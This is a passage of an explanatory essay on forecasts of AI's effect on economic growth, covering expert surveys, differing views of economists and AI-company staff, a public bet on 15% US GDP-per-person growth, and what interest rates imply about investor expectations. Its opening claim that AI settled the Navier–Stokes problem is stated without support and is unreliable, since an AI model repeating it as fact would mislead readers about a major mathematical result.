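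AI has also made discoveries outside AI research. It settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution. Carollo and colleagues cite this as an example of AI speeding up research in general.

These results are directly relevant to the models of automated research, in which acceleration depends on how many research tasks machines can do and how quickly they take over the rest. They make it harder to argue that AI can only assist researchers. But they provide little evidence about φ, because a burst of discoveries could also come from researchers using up ideas that AI has just brought within reach.

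They also don't show up in GDP yet. A mathematical proof has no price, so it directly affects GDP only through spending on producing it. An improvement to an AI model raises output only once firms use the model for something that customers value. New medicines and materials take even longer because someone has to test and manufacture them. If AI research started to accelerate in 2026, GDP statistics could look exactly as they do now.

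### Economists and AI insiders

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, is the most detailed survey of what experts expect. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent track records, and 401 members of the public.

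Respondents first predicted US growth, taking everything into account. The median was 2.5% a year in every group, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Respondents then predicted growth under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people.

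Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports these median forecasts for the rapid scenario:

| | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |

For 2050, the economists predicted growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.8% in the moderate one. They predicted only 1.5 percentage points more growth if machines outperform people at most work than if AI is a useful assistant.

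Growth of 3.5% is remarkably low compared with the 18% in Korinek and Suh's model, where machines can do everything. The economists could still be right, because AI that can do "most tasks" can't do all of them, and a few essential tasks that still need people can hold back growth. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI. But by 2050 firms would have had 20 years to adopt it, so delay alone is a weak reason for expecting 3.5%. One has to believe that people will keep a substantial share of essential tasks, or that investment or demand will fall short.

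Karger and colleagues also examined why experts disagree. An expert can predict faster growth because they consider rapid AI progress more likely or because they expect more growth from the same AI. The second reason accounts for most of the variation in forecasts, and the average economist already gives moderate or rapid progress a 61% probability. More impressive AI systems might therefore do little to bring the forecasts together.

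The survey ended in February, and AI has advanced a great deal since. But in another survey the institute ran in the spring, about 80% of each group still expected the world to have changed little by the end of 2030 (Pethokoukis, 2026, *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*).

People at AI companies tend to expect far more. The economist Tom Cunningham has collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth between 2025 and 2035 and divides them into two groups, "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Moll and Imas point to this collection as evidence that predictions of double-digit growth are common among insiders. They also quote several:

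- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10% to 15% a year.
- Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the post. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year.

Such statements are rarely precise enough to test. Jack Clark of Anthropic has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Clark called the prospect outlandish, but Furman's figures imply that GDP is already about $34 trillion, so reaching $44 trillion in four years would take growth of about 7% a year. If that includes inflation, that growth rate is barely unusual, because GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter. Four years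 at 6.2% would bring GDP to about $43 trillion.

Some forecasts, like Moll and Imas's 4% to 5%, fall between the two groups. The economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, EconoTimes reports.

The groups may disagree so much because insiders generalise from their own work, where AI is unusually useful. In a survey by Anthropic, 59% of its staff said that AI lets them do a suitable task in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) also found that more than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least four fifths of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expect this of their own jobs. The insiders may be seeing early what will later happen in other jobs, but programming is easier to automate than nursing or building.

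Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may also disagree because they start from different beliefs about how often history changes abruptly, so the same evidence about AI leads them to different conclusions. If so, they will probably keep disagreeing until growth itself changes.

### A bet on 15% growth

Some of them have put money on it. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, which the parties agreed on the social network X in August 2026, is about whether US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15% within a year at any time before the end of 2033. It consists of three separate bets:

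| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins as soon as GDP per person in any quarter up to the fourth quarter of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, which is the highest quarterly figure up to one year earlier. This rule excludes recoveries from recessions. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 80 and returned to 100 the next year, it would have grown by 25% without exceeding the old peak. The population count includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

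The bet uses BEA's published figures. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for BEA's third estimate for that quarter. The stakes rise with consumer prices. If the philosopher MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

More people may have joined the bet since August. A November roundup by the economist Arnold Kling, as EconoTimes describes it, gives Moll's stakes as $80,000 against $20,000 and adds the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. The August document lists neither of them, but its odds are the same.

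At odds of four to one, betting on fast growth makes sense for someone who thinks it has at least a 20% chance, and betting against it makes sense for someone who thinks the chance is lower. But the bet doesn't settle whether AI brings a one-off boost or an acceleration. The fast-growth side would win if growth hit 15% for a single year and output then plateaued. Moll would win if growth rose by 1.5 percentage points every year, from 2% in 2026 to 12.5% in 2033, even though it would be accelerating dramatically.

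Growth in GDP per person might fall just short of the threshold even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. GDP grows by 15.4% in that scenario, so if the population grew by 0.5%, GDP per person would rise by 14.8%.

### What interest rates imply

Explosive growth would make everyone richer, so an extra dollar from winning a bet on it, or from a loan being repaid, would matter less. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have little reason to save for then and more reason to borrow now. Interest rates then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

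The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish use this as a test of whether investors expect transformative AI. Rearranging the earlier equation for saving gives the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

real interest rate = impatience + x · growth of consumption

As before, x measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. At x = 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the interest rate by eight percentage points. Rates should also rise if investors expected AI to kill everyone, since there would be no point in saving. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in early 2023 that long-term real rates were too low for investors to expect either outcome within 30 years.

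The test is clever because it relies on people with a lot of money at stake, but it has trouble detecting expectations that are less than certain. Suppose growth is 2% for the next ten years, then either jumps to 10% for the following 20 years or remains at 2%. The table shows how much the chance of a jump adds to the interest rate on a safe 30-year loan.

| Chance of the boom | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
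| 20% | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 100% | 5.3 points | 10.7 points |

A 20% chance of the boom raises interest rates by far less than a fifth as much as a certain boom would, because lenders care most about the future in which they are relatively poor, which is the one without the boom. In this model, a 20% chance can't raise the 30-year rate by more than about 0.75 percentage points, however explosive the boom is. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider fast growth almost certain. They are only weak evidence against the 20% chance implied by the growth bet, since inflation, government borrowing or central banks could easily move rates by as much.

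Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi partly avoid this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at how rates changed around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth was more likely. But the study covers few releases and ends before AI agents could do a day's work.

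Higher interest rates would no longer be clear evidence of expected growth either. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) explains that investment in data centres already puts upward pressure on rates because companies compete for the same savings, though weaker housing investment has offset this for now. Data-centre investment would push rates up even if investors expected only a one-off boost from AI.

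Stock investors are more enthusiastic. Furman calculates that seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out. Their combined value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. But shareholders can make large gains from a one-off boost, or from a larger share of existing profits, so high stock prices don't show whether investors expect growth to keep accelerating.
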